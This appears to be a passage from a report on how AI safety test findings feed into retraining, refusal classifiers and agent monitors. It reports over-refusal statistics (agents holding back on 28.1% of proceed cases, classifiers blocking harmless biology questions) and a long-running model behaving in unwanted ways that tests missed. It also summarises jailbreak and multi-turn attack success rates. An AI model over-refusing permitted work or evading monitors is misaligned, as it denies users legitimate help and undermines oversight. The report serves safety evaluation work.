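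Both tested capabilities rather than safeguards, but like the 2025 rounds on safeguards, they depended on a developer's willingness to let outsiders remove protections. OpenAI responded by announcing a review of how it grants that permission. The review was to cover requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, isolation, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test, and incident reporting. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had resumed most of its evaluation activity by 1 October, after tightening its internet controls, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing its test designs. Precautions like these are worth the delay, but the delay takes significant time from a joint testing cycle. Two months would have taken up more than half of the OpenAI rounds in 2025.

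### Whether the safeguards became stronger

According to OpenAI, AISI believes that the safeguards of the full moderation system "were substantially strengthened" over the 2025 rounds. AISI's own short post, published at the same time, doesn't include this judgement, but it directs readers to the companies' accounts, which suggests that AISI had no serious objection. In its review of 2025, AISI says that its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities and drove "concrete mitigations". This is evidence that the companies made repairs, but weaker evidence of how much the repairs helped.

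AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Davies gives what appears to be the same comparison as an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Comparing two models can't separate the effect of joint testing from everything else that changed between them. AISI also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

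The 2026 results were mixed. In February AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in the spring AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version, the last step of the round. The public therefore can't tell from AISI's work whether the updates succeeded. The six hours can't be compared with the earlier seven to show a decline, because the requests, the safeguards and AISI's tools may all have differed.

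OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure the model's refusals, so they don't show how long AISI would now need to break the whole system.

The American institute has added little to the public evidence on safeguards. ABC News reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, that it had no permanent leader, and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The institute still works on methods, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on draft guidance. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI.

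AISI's access also became less certain. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already made its Mythos 5.1 model available to a group of US organisations without giving it to AISI. The administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. At the pace of the 2025 rounds, AISI could miss two weekly meetings in that time, along with the retest of anything OpenAI had fixed between them.

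## How a finding becomes a change in refusal behaviour

In response to the two institutes' findings, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly changed the classifiers and settings around their models. When the fault lies in the model's own answers, the developer usually has to retrain the model. Before a list of failed tests can become training data, someone has to work out what the failures have in common, why they happened and what the model should have answered instead.

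### From failed answers to training data

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator sends a checkpoint 200 requests for help with spying on someone the user knows, and the checkpoint helps with 30 of them. The testing team sorts these failures and finds that in 24 of them the user gave a caring reason, such as worry about a partner's safety or an elderly father's spending. The evaluator therefore reports the risk area to the training team as "covert monitoring for a caring reason".

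The training team next looks for the cause. Perhaps the safety training contained requests from stalkers and jealous partners but none from worried relatives, which the team can check by searching the data. Perhaps the reward model favours warm, helpful replies and so scores a sympathetic answer with instructions above a sympathetic refusal. The team can test this by writing both answers to a few requests and comparing their scores. Or perhaps the policy is unclear. Most developers would help a parent restrict a seven-year-old's tablet and would not help a husband track his wife, but their rules may not cover a 16-year-old or a father with dementia. If several policy staff label the 30 answers separately and often disagree, the developer needs to settle the rules before writing new examples, or the examples will contradict each other.

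Misdiagnosing the cause of a finding wastes a round of testing and retraining. New example answers help little if a later stage of training still rewards the opposite behaviour. Sometimes the fault lies outside the model. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put biology research prompts to 19 models and found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. They infer that the refusals arose somewhere on the route to the model, not in its weights. If so, retraining the model would not have changed them.

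If the cause in the example is missing data, the training team writes perhaps a few hundred requests of its own in which someone gives a caring reason for covert monitoring. It pairs each request with an answer that takes the worry seriously, declines to help with the secrecy and suggests an alternative, such as asking the father to share a view of his bank account. The team mixes these examples with its other training data and retrains the model.

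The evaluator then tests the next checkpoint with new requests from the same risk area. The test also needs to include harmless requests on similar subjects, requests from other risk areas and ordinary tasks, because training that repairs one behaviour can damage another. Even if failures fall from 30 to 8, the model may have started refusing harmless requests, such as explaining parental controls, or the training may have hidden the fault from this kind of test. Developers can automate much of this loop, but people still have to decide what a good answer is.

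Anthropic has described a case in which it changed the policy, though it then retrained a classifier rather than a model. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set its biology classifier to block almost all biology questions and pass them to a less capable model. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff then spent several weeks rewriting the rules that tell the classifier what to block, spelling out the harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, developed new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. They also checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use ones, meaning those that could serve either legitimate research or a weapon. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic gives no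 figure for the harmful requests that the new classifier misses, so readers cannot tell how much protection was lost, if any.

### Why harmful examples need harmless partners

Training on new refusals can easily make a model refuse too broadly. Suppose the training team adds the request "How can I read my partner's messages without her noticing?" and pairs it with a refusal. If every new example about secretly reading messages ends in a refusal, the model can fit the data by refusing whenever similar words appear. It may then also refuse a user who asks, "How can I tell if my partner is reading my messages without my noticing?" That user may be a victim of the behaviour the refusal was meant to prevent.

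Adding the second request with a helpful answer removes this shortcut. The two requests share most of their words, so the model can fit both examples only by learning that it matters whose messages they are. Such examples are boundary data, which the Nova 2 staff gave as one reason safety improved unevenly between versions, so the training team has to test both sides of the boundary after adding them.

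Evaluators can build tests on the same principle. RefusalBench contains 47 sets of three prompts. Each prompt in a set gives the same task, such as designing a protein that binds to a target, but the targets differ in risk. The first is a harmless human protein, the second is a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the third is a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. If a model refuses some prompts in a set but not others, it is probably responding to the target's risk rather than the wording of the task.

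Weidener and colleagues found that models given the same prompts refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of them, but a high refusal rate did not mean good judgement. On the leaderboard run by their company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 75% of all prompts and Grok 4.20 refused 46%. Claude refused every prompt in the riskiest group but also 33% of the harmless ones, a gap of 67 percentage points. Grok refused 82% of the riskiest prompts and 3% of the harmless ones, a gap of 79 points, so it separated the two groups better while refusing less overall. Whether a model should refuse the riskiest prompts depends on the developer's policy, since they too describe research tasks, but refusing a third of the harmless ones is much harder to defend.

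A count of refusals also misses partial answers. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models hedged on the riskiest prompts but still gave some help. A training team that saw only the refusal rate would not know whether to teach those models to refuse more often or to leave out particular details.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycle for Phi-3

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually full account of the "break-fix" cycle Microsoft used to train its Phi-3 language models for safety. Microsoft assembled safety data, trained the model on it, and ran automated tests to choose a version for a red team to attack. After the attacks, staff used both sets of results to identify weaknesses for the next batch of data to address. Microsoft repeated the cycle several times.

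The red team was inside Microsoft, so this was not a joint testing cycle, but it worked independently of the safety training team and took its harm categories from a company-wide standard. These categories did not necessarily match those in the training data, so the red team could find faults that the trainers had not prepared for. Its testers played two kinds of user, one who asks for harmful content outright and one who tries well-known tricks. Software scored many of the answers, and people checked the scores and corrected mistakes.

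Between rounds, Microsoft improved public safety datasets, partly by having GPT-4 write new answers, and built its own datasets for specific risks the red team had reported. It used both kinds of dataset for supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation, depending on which worked better. It also trained several candidate models on different mixtures of data and compared them before sending one to the red team. Haider and colleagues do not list the changes round by round, so a reader can't trace any single finding from the red team's report to the repaired model.

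On a set of the red team's prompts, the finished models gave 75% fewer harmful answers on average than before the cycle. Haider and colleagues argue that repetition reduced many more risks than a single round of training typically can, but this comparison is between models with and without safety training, so it doesn't measure how much the later rounds added to the first. The prompts also came from the team whose findings had guided the training, so the models may have improved less against other attacks.

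Microsoft reports how the finished models performed on XSTest, a public test with 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, many of which resemble harmful requests. It gives no before-and-after figures for over-refusal.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Phi-2 (Microsoft's earlier model) | 1.5% | 0.4% |
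| Gemma 7B (Google) | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Phi-2 almost never refused anything, while Phi-3-small refused nearly all the harmful requests and more than a quarter of the harmless ones. Haider and colleagues describe this as a well-known trade-off between being helpful and being harmless. But the table also shows that developers can reduce this trade-off. Llama 3 refused slightly more harmful requests than Phi-3-medium and only about a fifth as many harmless ones. Haider and colleagues understate the difference when they say that Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium.

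In August 2024 Microsoft extended the work to Phi-3.5, which handles more languages. Fluent speakers attacked one version in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English and found its safety similar in all four, although it often refused in English when the request was in another language. But in an automated test with about 2,800 malicious prompts per language, the smaller Phi-3.5-mini refused 87% in French and only 60% in Japanese. A failure to refuse does not always mean a harmful answer, but a gap this wide would justify examining the Japanese answers more closely in the next round.

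### When a stricter model is worth the extra refusals

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests and 0.1% of them are harmful. A fix cuts the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer from 10% to 4%, but raises over-refusal from 1% to 2%.

| | Before the fix | After the fix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, out of 1,000 harmful requests | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| Wrongful refusals, out of 999,000 harmless requests | 9,990 | 19,980 | +9,990 |

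The fix prevents 60 harmful answers at the cost of 9,990 wrongful refusals, or about 167 refusals for each harmful answer. It is worthwhile if one harmful answer does more damage than 167 wrongful refusals. In general, if $p$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $\Delta h$ the fall in the rate of harmful answers and $\Delta r$ the rise in over-refusal, the number of wrongful refusals per harmful answer prevented is

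$$\frac{(1-p)\,\Delta r}{p\,\Delta h}$$

The severity of the harm matters most. Few developers would annoy 167 people to prevent one crude joke, but most would do so to stop one person getting real help with a biological weapon. Anthropic reasoned this way when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked.

The trade-off also depends on the share of requests that are harmful. If 1% are harmful instead of 0.1%, the same fix prevents 600 harmful answers and causes 9,900 wrongful refusals, or 16.5 wrongful refusals for each harmful answer prevented. A developer can therefore reduce this ratio by making the model stricter only in a risk area where harmful requests are common. This is another reason to define the risk area narrowly before writing any training data.

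How much a refusal disrupts a user's work depends on what they are doing. Someone chatting can rephrase a refused question. An attacker can too, so the fix may prevent fewer than 60 harmful answers. But Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model runs a chain of scientific tools, a refusal at any step stops the whole job. If a task has 20 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of a wrongful refusal, about 18% of tasks will fail. If the chance is 2%, about 33% will.

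A test can easily detect that this fix reduces harmful answers but miss that it increases over-refusal. An evaluator needs about 280 harmful requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in harmful answers from 10% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the rise in over-refusal from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 harmless requests for each. XSTest's 250 harmless requests would probably be too few, unless the rise were much larger on them because they resemble harmful ones.

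### Over-refusal in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows the trade-off more directly than usual, because it reports results for the same models with and without the system prompt of Anthropic's chat product. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. The tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages.

| Model | Harmful answers: without prompt → with prompt | Over-refusal: without prompt → with prompt |
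|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% → 0.47% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% → 1.46% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% → 0.80% | 0.59% → 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% → 0.46% | 0.01% → 0.59% |

The system prompt reduced harmful answers from all four models, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests. For each percentage point drop in harmful answers, over-refusal rose by only 0.07 points for Fable 5.1 but by 0.38 points for Sonnet 5. The harmless prompts all concern sensitive subjects, so ordinary users will see these refusals less often than the table suggests.

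Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave more harmful answers than Opus 5, mostly to questions about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request and then add practical details meant to make drug use less dangerous. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, but Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted them as failures. More examples of refusals would not settle whether such advice is harmful or protective, so how to respond to this finding is partly a policy question.

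Changing the system prompt is faster than retraining. When Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, handled conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, Anthropic fixed most of the problem by updating the chat product's system prompt and was also working to correct the behaviour in training. The prompt update does not help businesses that use the models through the API without that prompt, so fixing the behaviour for them still requires retraining.

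Earlier models had shown that safety can improve with almost no measurable increase in over-refusal. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported that the rate of harmless answers to harmful requests had risen from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1. Over-refusal went from 0.05% to 0.08%, well within the margin of error. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reported a harmless-answer rate of 99.78% for Opus 4.5 and an over-refusal rate of 0.23%, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. When a model fails so few harmful tests, the over-refusal score is more useful for deciding what to fix next. The trade-off remained clear in some areas, including cybersecurity, where Anthropic's June 2026 tests of its coding agent found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

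Outside tests found far more over-blocking than these figures suggest. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions to Fable 5. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, saw the system pass about 8% of its tasks to a weaker model. Anthropic's table, however, lists an over-refusal rate of 0.01% for Fable 5 without the system prompt. The results are compatible because Anthropic ran its tests without the extra classifiers used in the product. Evaluators therefore have to test the model together with its safeguards to learn what users experience, and test it alone to guide retraining.

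Over-blocking also has a commercial cost. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. This gives developers a reason to address over-refusal quickly, perhaps more quickly than a rare harmful answer that no customer complains about.

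Models that act on a user's behalf seem to err towards caution. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether they go ahead with a step at work or hold back. Across 30 combinations of models and settings, they held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. The test includes many cases designed to provoke one mistake or the other, so the rates do not describe ordinary work, but they suggest that safety training for such models needs many more examples of when to proceed.

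### How findings get lost between testers and trainers

A finding changes refusal behaviour only if it reaches someone with the time and authority to act on it. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who carry out, manage or study red teaming. Eleven described testing that began only after the software was built. At that stage a serious finding means expensive rework, and managers may prefer not to hear it. One tester at an outsourcing firm recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of testing, that they should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later. Another had found a flaw in the basic design of a weather-prediction system. The defenders could not repair it, and furious managers ordered the testers to stop.

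Some problems are never found because the test is too narrow. One tester used a list of four to five thousand banned terms and checked whether the model would reproduce them. An engineer at an online shop said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, which was enough to avoid the regulator's attention. A company with that aim has little reason to fix anything the regulator doesn't check.

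Teams can also skip retests. A manager told one interviewee to use his imagination and avoid attacks already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed those. If everyone assumes this, nobody checks whether the fixes worked. Testers may also lack the standing to insist on a retest. One government project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers.

Ren and colleagues found their interviewees through social networks and referrals, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience, so the study shows some ways a handover can fail but not how often it fails at large AI developers. A joint testing cycle avoids the late start, and its syncs put testers in contact with the people who must act on a finding. But this close contact has a drawback. One interviewee said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults where the developers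 have already built defences.

Outsiders rarely learn whether handing findings to a developer led to a fix. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them by AI companies. All six found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision against release. The companies often gave few details of their fixes and had no common standard for reporting improvement, so it was hard to tell whether they had dealt with the risks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly warns that red teaming can become something done for show, and points to "violet teaming", which combines finding faults with fixing them.

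Feffer and colleagues propose that every exercise end by deciding who will make the repair, how to measure its effect and who is accountable for it. For a change in refusal behaviour, a short record of each finding could list the risk area, the suspected cause, the person responsible, the change to the data, reward or policy, and the retest results on both harmful and harmless requests. Amazon and Microsoft have published accounts of whole cycles, but neither has published such a record for any finding.

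## Safety over many turns of conversation

A fix can pass a retest that uses only single messages and still fail in a long conversation, so developers have to test and train for multi-turn safety separately.

### Why a model may refuse at first and fail later

Even if a model reliably refuses outright requests for help with a harmful task, a user can spread the task over several messages, none of which looks harmful by itself. A model that assesses each message separately will not refuse any of them.

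A chat model's own answers make it harder to keep a long conversation safe. The model reads the whole conversation before each reply, including its earlier replies, and tends to stay consistent with them, so one partly harmful answer can make another more likely. Anthropic compares changing course at that point to steering a ship that is already moving.

Safety training often does little to prepare a model for conversations with many turns, because the training examples are short. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares safety datasets for models that read both text and images. The largest of the earlier datasets has about 100,000 examples, each with a single turn.

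Safety can also weaken when nobody is attacking the model. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but break its rules many messages later.

Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm show how much a single-message test can miss. The table gives the share of appropriate responses. In the last column, the model took over real conversations that an older model had sometimes handled badly.

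| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Multi-turn conversations | Conversations taken over midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models look almost equally good on single messages. Some of the drop in the multi-turn column comes from a stricter standard, since that test also checks whether the model asks clarifying questions and offers help without being overbearing. But the same standard applied to all three models, and the 30-point gap between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 barely showed in the single-message results.

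### How small risks add up

If a model has a 2% chance of breaking a rule at each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten turns is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

Real turns are not independent, because each reply depends on the earlier ones. The exact formula for $T$ turns is

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1 - h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the chance that the model fails at turn $t$ if it has not failed before. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, prove that if this chance is never below some minimum, the simple calculation with that minimum gives a lower limit, even without independence. So if $h_t$ is always at least 2%, the risk over ten turns is at least 18%. The simple calculation goes wrong when someone measures the failure rate on first messages and assumes that it stays the same.

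The true risk can be much higher. If $h_t$ starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point per turn as the user builds on earlier answers, the model will fail in 49% of ten-turn conversations. The risk can also be lower if failures are concentrated in certain conversations. Suppose the model has a 10% risk per turn in a fifth of conversations and no risk in the rest. Its average risk on the first turn is still 2%, but it will fail in only 13% of ten-turn conversations, because extra turns add no risk to the other four-fifths.

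Tests have found that failure rates over several turns can be higher or lower than the first-turn rate would predict if the turns were independent. In *Dynamic Evaluation with Cognitive Reasoning for Multi-turn Safety of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) had an AI tester adapt its questions to the model's replies over five turns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in 0.6% of conversations at the first turn. Independent turns would have brought that to 2.8% by the fifth, but it reached 7.5%. ChatGPT-4o failed in 16% at the first turn and 46% by the fifth, below the 59% expected from independent turns, perhaps because the conversations it handled badly mostly failed early. Both models are now old, but newer ones could differ from the prediction in the same ways.

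*TAF-MED* (2026) measured unsafe answers in 4,000 conversations in which users said they meant to treat themselves medically. Models gave unsafe answers at 26.4% of first turns, 63.0% of second turns and 53.1% of third turns. They gave at least one unsafe answer in 71.6% of conversations, more than the 60% predicted by applying the first-turn rate to all three turns. If failures at each turn had been independent, the figure would have been 87%, but it was lower because models often failed more than once in the same conversation.

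Evaluators also have to decide how long a test conversation should be. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measured when models gave in on a task that required them to wait. Some models had a low, nearly constant risk of giving in, some mostly failed in the first few steps, and others had a second peak in failures near the end of a 20-step task. The task tested patience, not safety, but if harmful requests produce similar patterns, a five-turn test will miss the late failures.

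### Cisco's comparison of closed models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) presents Cisco's comparison of 15 closed models, whose weights the developers keep private. Each model received the same 2,006 single messages, 30,090 in total. The multi-turn part consisted of 6,986 attack attempts in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Cisco tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product might have.

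Attack success rates (ASR) ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-turn attacks and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The table lists eight of the models in order of single-turn ASR.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
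| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning failed almost equally often on single messages, but over multiple turns Nova had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of all 15 models and Grok had the highest. A buyer who saw only the single-turn results would have had no reason to prefer either. Turning on Grok's reasoning roughly halved its multi-turn ASR.

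These multi-turn figures are success rates per attempt, not per conversation, and each conversation had about 4.8 attempts on average. For Nova 2 Lite, the share of conversations with a successful attack could be as low as about 8%, if all the successes came in the same few conversations, or as high as 38%, if no conversation had more than one. A model's multi-turn ASR can therefore be lower than its single-turn ASR even if a persistent attacker is more likely to succeed at some point in a conversation than with a single prompt.

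The ranking of the top models is also uncertain. With about 466 attempts per model, the 3.3-percentage-point gap between Nova 2 Lite and Claude Opus 4.5 could be due to chance, especially because attempts in the same conversation are not independent. Chance is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap between Nova 2 Lite and the older Nova Lite.

That improvement fits Red Hat's claim that the joint cycle with Chatterbox Labs made Nova 2 safer over many turns. But the comparison cannot show that the cycle caused it, because Cisco had no version of Nova 2 Lite trained without Chatterbox's findings. The older Nova models also had a much lower ASR over many turns than on single messages, so this unusual pattern existed before the Nova 2 cycle. Nova 2 Lite also still failed on a third of single messages, which is a poor result for a model whose developer had repeatedly tested it with jailbreaks.

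Cisco argues in its blog post about the study that companies need protection outside the model because no model is safe under repeated attack. Cisco sells a security product, AI Defense, which is a reason for caution about that general conclusion. There is less reason to doubt the ranking, since Cisco gains little by placing an Amazon model first.

### Training on whole conversations

To fix a multi-turn failure, the training team needs to know roughly where in the conversation it begins. If a model usually goes wrong around the sixth message, examples with one or two messages may not reproduce the problem.

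*TRACE* (2026), which is unrelated to the paper of the same name by Li and colleagues, describes one way to build longer examples. It cuts each conversation at every user message, so a conversation of eight turns becomes eight training examples. If the harmful aim becomes clear only at the sixth message, the right response is to help in the first five examples and refuse in the last three. Such examples can teach a model to refuse late in a dialogue without treating every opening question as suspicious.

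Hu and colleagues trained the same small model on either single-turn or multi-turn examples and tested it on conversations of up to ten turns. The original model scored 12.6% for safety, compared with 21.8% after fine-tuning on single-turn examples and 41.6% after fine-tuning on multi-turn examples. When they added reinforcement learning, the single-turn version fell to 17.1% and the multi-turn version rose to 55.5%.

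During reinforcement learning, a second model wrote follow-up messages that targeted the first model's current weaknesses. The reward for each conversation combined the score of its worst turn with its average score:

$$R = \lambda \min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\bar r$$

If nine turns score 1 and one scores 0, the average is 0.9, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ the reward is 0.45. Many good answers therefore cannot fully make up for one bad answer. Without this rule, safety fell from 55.5% to 51.1%, so the rule accounted for only a small part of the improvement.

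The test was more lenient. A judge scored each turn from −3 to 3, and a conversation needed an average safety score of at least 2.8 to pass. Nine turns with a score of 3 and one with a score of 1 would just pass, although Hu and colleagues count any score below 2 as a failure elsewhere in their analysis. They also report that conversations with even one unsafe turn became rarer, which makes the improvement more convincing.

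Li and colleagues made models much more resistant to multi-turn attacks without using any multi-turn examples. They trained five models on 400 harmful requests, each with a safe answer and a harmful one. Their method gives extra weight to words in the safe answer that lead towards a refusal. In the harmful answer, it focuses on words that the model has become more likely to produce, and on likely alternatives to them. Across seven kinds of multi-turn attack, the average attack success rate was 29.0%, compared with 51.9% for the best competing method on each model. All the methods used the same 400 requests, so how a developer trains on short examples can matter a great deal.

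But over-refusal also increased. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models, refused 17.2% of safe prompts after training, up from 5.5%. A different setting reduced this to 12.2% while raising the average attack success rate only from 27.1% to 31.3%. Even with the default setting, the most effective of the seven attacks succeeded 54% of the time on average across the five models.

### Recovering from a partial mistake

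A model that has already given part of a harmful answer needs to stop, even though its earlier replies set a pattern of complying. It does not learn this from example conversations that contain no mistakes. Hu and colleagues, for instance, removed any conversation with an unsafe turn from their fine-tuning data, so the model could encounter its own mistakes only later, during reinforcement learning. A training team can add conversations in which a partly harmful answer is followed by a reply that corrects it. The team should train the model to produce only the correction, or the model may also learn the mistake.

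A model that recovers well when conversations go wrong in one risk area may not do so in another. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of the suicide and self-harm conversations it took over midway. In a similar test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, Anthropic found that the model changed course appropriately only 10% of the time. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time, which Anthropic attributes to training that emphasised pushback, sometimes so much that users could find it excessive. The 10% and the 91% are not directly comparable because the sycophancy test included conversations that had not necessarily gone wrong, but a developer would still need to test recovery separately in each risk area.

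### Why harmless long conversations matter

If all the long conversations in the training data end in a refusal, a model can learn to refuse requests simply because a conversation is long. Including harmless long conversations helps prevent this. The training data in *TRACE* includes 4,000 adversarial conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones, and others that move towards a sensitive but harmless request.

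Some models become less helpful as harmless conversations go on. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) gave four models 30 harmless scenarios with 20 prompts each. The share of prompts that DeepSeek-R1 answered fully fell from 70% to 56%, and Qwen2-VL's fell from just under 40% to 27%. A model should also be able to withdraw a mistaken refusal. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether a model becomes helpful once the user has explained a harmless purpose.

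OpenAI has tried to make its models more careful in long conversations without making ordinary ones worse. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated responses or gave other advice. OpenAI then reported over 95% reliability on a new set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail them. The clinicians agreed on only 71–77% of ratings, so the right answer is sometimes a matter of judgement.

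OpenAI later trained ChatGPT to consider earlier signs of danger when interpreting a request. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gives no starting rates, so readers cannot tell how many failures remained. OpenAI also compared everyday chats with and without added notes on earlier safety concerns, and users had no meaningful preference.

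### Teaching a monitor when to stop an agent

When a model acts as an agent, a late failure may be irreversible. During limited internal use, OpenAI found that a model designed to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on that behavior, and strengthened the model and its safeguards before restoring access.

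In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that examines each action before an AI agent carries it out. The monitor can let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop the action. Its training data marks the step at which danger first becomes visible and the last step at which stopping would prevent harm. The monitor loses reward for intervening too early or too late.

In each round, Gu and colleagues used gaps in the data and the monitor's errors to decide which new examples to create. They paired each new unsafe record with a harmless one that had the same goal and beginning but differed in one detail, such as a permission or a recipient. For example, an agent might send a customer list to an authorised auditor in one record and to a stranger in the other. A monitor that stops every agent handling personal data would wrongly stop the agent in the harmless record.

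The table compares two sizes of StepSafe with other monitors on five sets of agent records.

| Monitor | Unsafe tasks not stopped in time | Safe tasks left uninterrupted |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, smaller version | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |

ShieldAgent missed few unsafe tasks but interrupted nearly two-thirds of the safe ones. StepSafe's smaller version did better than StepGuard on both measures. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model instructed to act as a monitor, did better still.

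Gu and colleagues also tested the smaller version on 327 pairs of safe and unsafe records from the same tasks. It judged both records correctly in 75.5% of pairs, up from 36.4% before training. Training on violations alone made it interrupt more safe tasks, which the researchers corrected by adding rules drawn from its false alarms. Removing all the new red-team examples made the monitor worse on every overall measure. The researchers did not test removing only the matched harmless examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the matching.

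## Whether repeated rounds make models safer in controlled experiments

Gu and colleagues could tell that new red-team examples helped their monitor because they also trained a version without them. A similar comparison could show whether, for the same effort, several rounds of finding and fixing faults through joint testing make a model safer than one large round, or than the same amount of ordinary training data.

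### Why company accounts cannot settle this

Amazon and Microsoft both reported safer models at the end of their cycles. But as with Nova 2, the model, its training data and often the staff also change between versions for reasons unrelated to the testing, and any of these changes can affect the attack success rate.

Suppose the attack success rate falls from 12% to 5% over three rounds, but only to 7% in a second model trained without the evaluator's findings. The findings then account for two of the seven percentage points of improvement. To show that the rounds were worth repeating, the developer also needs a third model, trained on the same number of findings, all from testing the first checkpoint. If this model reaches 5.5%, retesting each new checkpoint lowered the rate by only half a point more than one large round did.

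Training extra copies of a large commercial model for comparison is expensive, and none of the company accounts discussed so far includes them. Researchers have made parts of this comparison on smaller models, and one experiment covered all of it.

### Experiments with human attackers

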